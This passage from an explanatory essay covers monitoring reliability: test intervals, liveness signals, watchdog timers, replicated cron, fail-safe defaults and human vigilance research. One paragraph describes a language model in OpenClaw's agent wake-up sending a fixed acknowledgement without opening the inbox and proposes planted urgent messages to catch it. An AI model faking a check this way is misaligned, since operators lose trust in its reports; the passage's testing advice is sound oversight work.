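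If the watcher is out of action during tests, testing too often can do harm. With failure rate λ, time between tests T and test duration d, its unavailability is λT/2 + d/T. This is lowest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(2d/λ). For a watcher that fails on average once every 50 years, the best interval is about 39 days if a test takes an hour and about five days if it takes a minute.

These figures assume that the watcher's failures are independent of the deviations. If the watcher runs on the same machine as the booking server, a power failure stops both. If 1% of deviations also stop the watcher, this adds 0.12 missed deviations a year, as many as testing only once a year would. More frequent tests can't reduce that number, because the watcher works until the deviation stops it. FirstEnergy's alarms were not independent of the grid either. According to The Register, an unusual combination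 of events and alarms on the monitored equipment triggered the bug, so the software was most likely to fail when operators most needed it. An attacker may also disable a watcher before doing anything that would set it off.

The formula also assumes that a test finds every kind of failure. The diagnostics at 15:08, for example, checked for running processes and found them. Suppose tests on the booking site miss a tenth of the possible failures. These missed failures occur at a rate of 0.002 a year, so after five years there is a 1% chance that the watcher has failed in a way the tests can't detect, however often the operator runs them.

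### Who checks the checker

Someone or something has to start the monthly test. If a timer starts it, the timer may also fail silently. A second timer that checks the first may fail the same way, so every checker seems to need another checker.

Adding a checker helps at first, because the site then misses a deviation only when the watcher and the checker are both down. If each is down 0.08% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down less than a millionth of the time. At 12 deviations a year, the site would miss about one every 120,000 years. That figure is unrealistic because an unpaid bill, a bad update or a fire will stop both long before then, and would stop another checker in the same building too. It makes more sense to put the checker somewhere else, with a different supplier and power supply, than to add more.

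**Liveness signals** need only a very simple checker. The watcher sends a message every minute to a service run by another company, and the service phones the operator if the messages stop. The service only has to compare the time of the last message with a clock, so it doesn't need to understand the booking site. Networks lose messages, so the service should wait until several in a row are missing. If one message in a thousand is lost at random, phoning after a single missing message would cause about 526 false alarms a year. Waiting for three in a row would cause about one in 1,900 years, although real network faults often last several minutes and would cause false alarms more often.

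A liveness signal shows only that the part that sends it is working. A separate thread could have kept sending messages from FirstEnergy's server while the alarms were frozen. The signal should therefore pass through the same steps as a real alarm. For example, the operator can keep a dummy server switched off and have the watcher report it as down every minute. If those reports stop, one of the steps has failed.

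A language model that keeps watch needs the same kind of test. In OpenClaw's agent wake-up, a model that sends the fixed acknowledgement without opening the inbox looks the same as one that opened it and found nothing urgent. The operator can occasionally send an urgent message to the inbox and check whether the model reports it.

For the power grid, NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* required an "alarm process monitor" that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) says that a stalled alarm processor should not stop the monitor too. But it allows the monitor to be part of the same system, so a system-wide fault could still stop both.

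**Watchdog timers** need no outside service. A watchdog timer is a small circuit that counts down and restarts the computer when it reaches zero. A working program keeps resetting the count, so the computer restarts only if the resets stop. The circuit is simple and does not depend on the program it checks. An infinite loop in the alarm program leads to a restart if that program resets the timer only after it finishes processing an event, but the loop can continue forever if a separate process resets the timer. Even a well-placed reset would not have helped at Dhahran, where the program kept running but produced wrong answers.

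In **mutual checking**, two watchers on different machines send each other liveness signals, and each raises an alarm if the other stops sending them. This catches the failure of either watcher, but not of both at once. If the connection between them breaks, neither can tell whether the other has failed. If each then takes over the other's work, the booking server gets two responders.

### A scheduler that survives the loss of a machine

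Ordinary cron avoids this difficulty by running on one machine, but it stops when that machine does. Google built a version of cron that runs copies on several machines. The copies keep a shared record using Paxos, a procedure that works as long as more than half of them can communicate, so a service with five copies survives the loss of any two. One copy, the leader, starts the jobs, and the others choose a new leader if it fails. A copy cut off from the rest can't gather a majority, so it can't become a second leader.

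The extra reliability makes the scheduler much more complicated. Besides comparing a timetable with a clock, Google's version has to elect leaders, keep the copies of its record identical, and stop an old leader from starting jobs after it has been replaced. Several processes now share data, as they did when FirstEnergy's race condition arose. For the hotel chain, one plain scheduler that sends a liveness signal to an outside service is probably better. A certificate renewal can wait a day while someone replaces a broken machine. Only crashes need a response within minutes, and a second machine can check for them independently.

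Even when the scheduler's copies agree, a crash at the wrong moment can leave it unclear whether a job has started. If the leader records a job as started but crashes before starting it, its successor treats the job as running, and the job never runs. If the leader instead starts the job first and crashes before recording it, the successor starts it again. The successor can sometimes resolve this by checking for the job on the machine where it should be running, but this takes more code and fails if that machine doesn't respond.

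Google's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron* explains that neither mistake is always the better one. A job that clears unused data every five minutes can miss a turn, and it can also safely run twice. A monthly payroll job must not miss its turn. A newsletter must not go out twice. The same choice arises for jobs at the hotel chain:

| Job | If a run is skipped | If a run is doubled |
|---|---|---|
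| Nightly certificate check | The next night's check makes up for it | The site gets a spare certificate |
| Disk clean-up | The next high reading starts another | Two responders look for the same old files |
| Server restart | The site stays down until the next trigger | The second restart may interrupt a repair |
| Charging guests' cards | The hotel gets its money late | Guests pay twice |

Google generally prefers skipping a run to doubling one, because a skipped run is easier to fix. A person can start a missed payroll job by hand, but nobody can recall a newsletter that was sent twice. An earlier version of the account in ACM Queue adds that the owners of cron jobs can and should monitor them. The preference depends on this monitoring because skipped runs are harder to notice than doubled ones. Guests complain when they pay twice, but a job that never ran leaves no output for anyone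 to complain about.

### Defaults that need no checker

Some machines switch to a safe state when a signal stops, even if nothing detects the loss. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off. If a hose breaks or the carriages separate, the pressure falls and the brakes go on. This doesn't depend on a working checker, so the chain of checkers can end there.

Software can do the same with permissions that expire. Suppose a responder's access to the server lasts two minutes, and the dispatcher renews it every minute until the task reaches its time limit. If the dispatcher stops running, the responder loses access within two minutes, whatever it was doing. Another program has to enforce the expiry, but that program only compares a time with a clock. This also gives the operator an off switch that works when the dispatcher is broken.

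Equifax's inspection device defaulted to letting traffic through when it couldn't inspect it. If it had blocked that traffic instead, the company's website would probably have gone down on the day the device's certificate expired. Customers would have complained, and someone would have looked for the cause. Equifax would have lost some hours of service but found the fault long before the attackers arrived.

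The booking site as a whole has no such default, because the harm to prevent is the site going down. If the site shut itself down whenever the watcher stopped, a possible outage would become a certain one. Switching off a Patriot battery likewise makes it safe in one sense, but it can't intercept anything while it's off. A default can also protect one part of a system and harm the whole. Power lines disconnect automatically when they touch a tree, which is the right response to a short circuit, but in Ohio every disconnection increased the load on the rest of the grid's lines.

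An operator can still choose separate defaults for the service and for the components allowed to change it. If the watcher's signal stops, the site can stay up while every responder loses its permissions, updates wait, and the outside service phones a person. The site is then unprotected until someone repairs the watcher. At 12 deviations a year, the chance of one during an eight-hour night is about 1%. Most operators would accept that risk for one night, but the arrangement depends on someone answering the phone.

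### People as the last watcher

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that airborne radar operators missed signs of submarines on their screens, especially late in a watch. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test to study this and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, once a second. Twelve times every half hour it jumped twice the usual distance, and the person watching had to press a key. In a two-hour session, people missed about one in six of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. The performance of those who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not decline in this way.

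Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Boredom was an early explanation, but Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that watching for rare signals is hard, stressful work that uses up mental resources. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that some of the apparent loss of perception could have other causes, such as people becoming more reluctant to report a signal. Rest would help with exhaustion, but it would do less for someone who has learned to expect almost no signals.

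People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, even in short tasks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. On the booking site, about one price check in 9,000 coincides with a deviation. The experiment didn't test targets that rare, but it gives little reason to expect that someone watching those readings all night would do well.

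In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Mackworth's results imply that nobody can do this monitoring for long, so the designers add automatic alarms. Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system was not working. One traditional answer was to make the operator write down readings at regular intervals, but she pointed out that people can do this without taking in what the numbers mean. The flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts went unreported in much the same way.

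She also observed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. On the booking site, a server that leaks memory may crash every few days, and the restart rule brings it back within minutes. Nobody notices the problem until the crashes come too fast for restarts to keep up. A weekly count of restarts, sent to a person, would show the trend earlier.

People who take over in an emergency also need skills that they lose when automation does the work every day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in operator training. An operator who has never restarted the booking server by hand will be slow to do it when both the watcher and the responder have failed.

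A person seems more useful as an occasional tester than as a permanent watcher. The administrator at Equifax found the expired certificate during a routine check, a bounded task with a list of things to look at. The hotel chain could have one employee switch off a spare server at ten o'clock on the first of every month, and another follow the written steps for restarting it when the alarm arrives. That would test the watcher, the phone connection and the second employee's skills together. Both employees should know the date, so that if the phone hasn't rung by five past ten, the second can ask whether the first forgot the test. If not, the alarm is broken.
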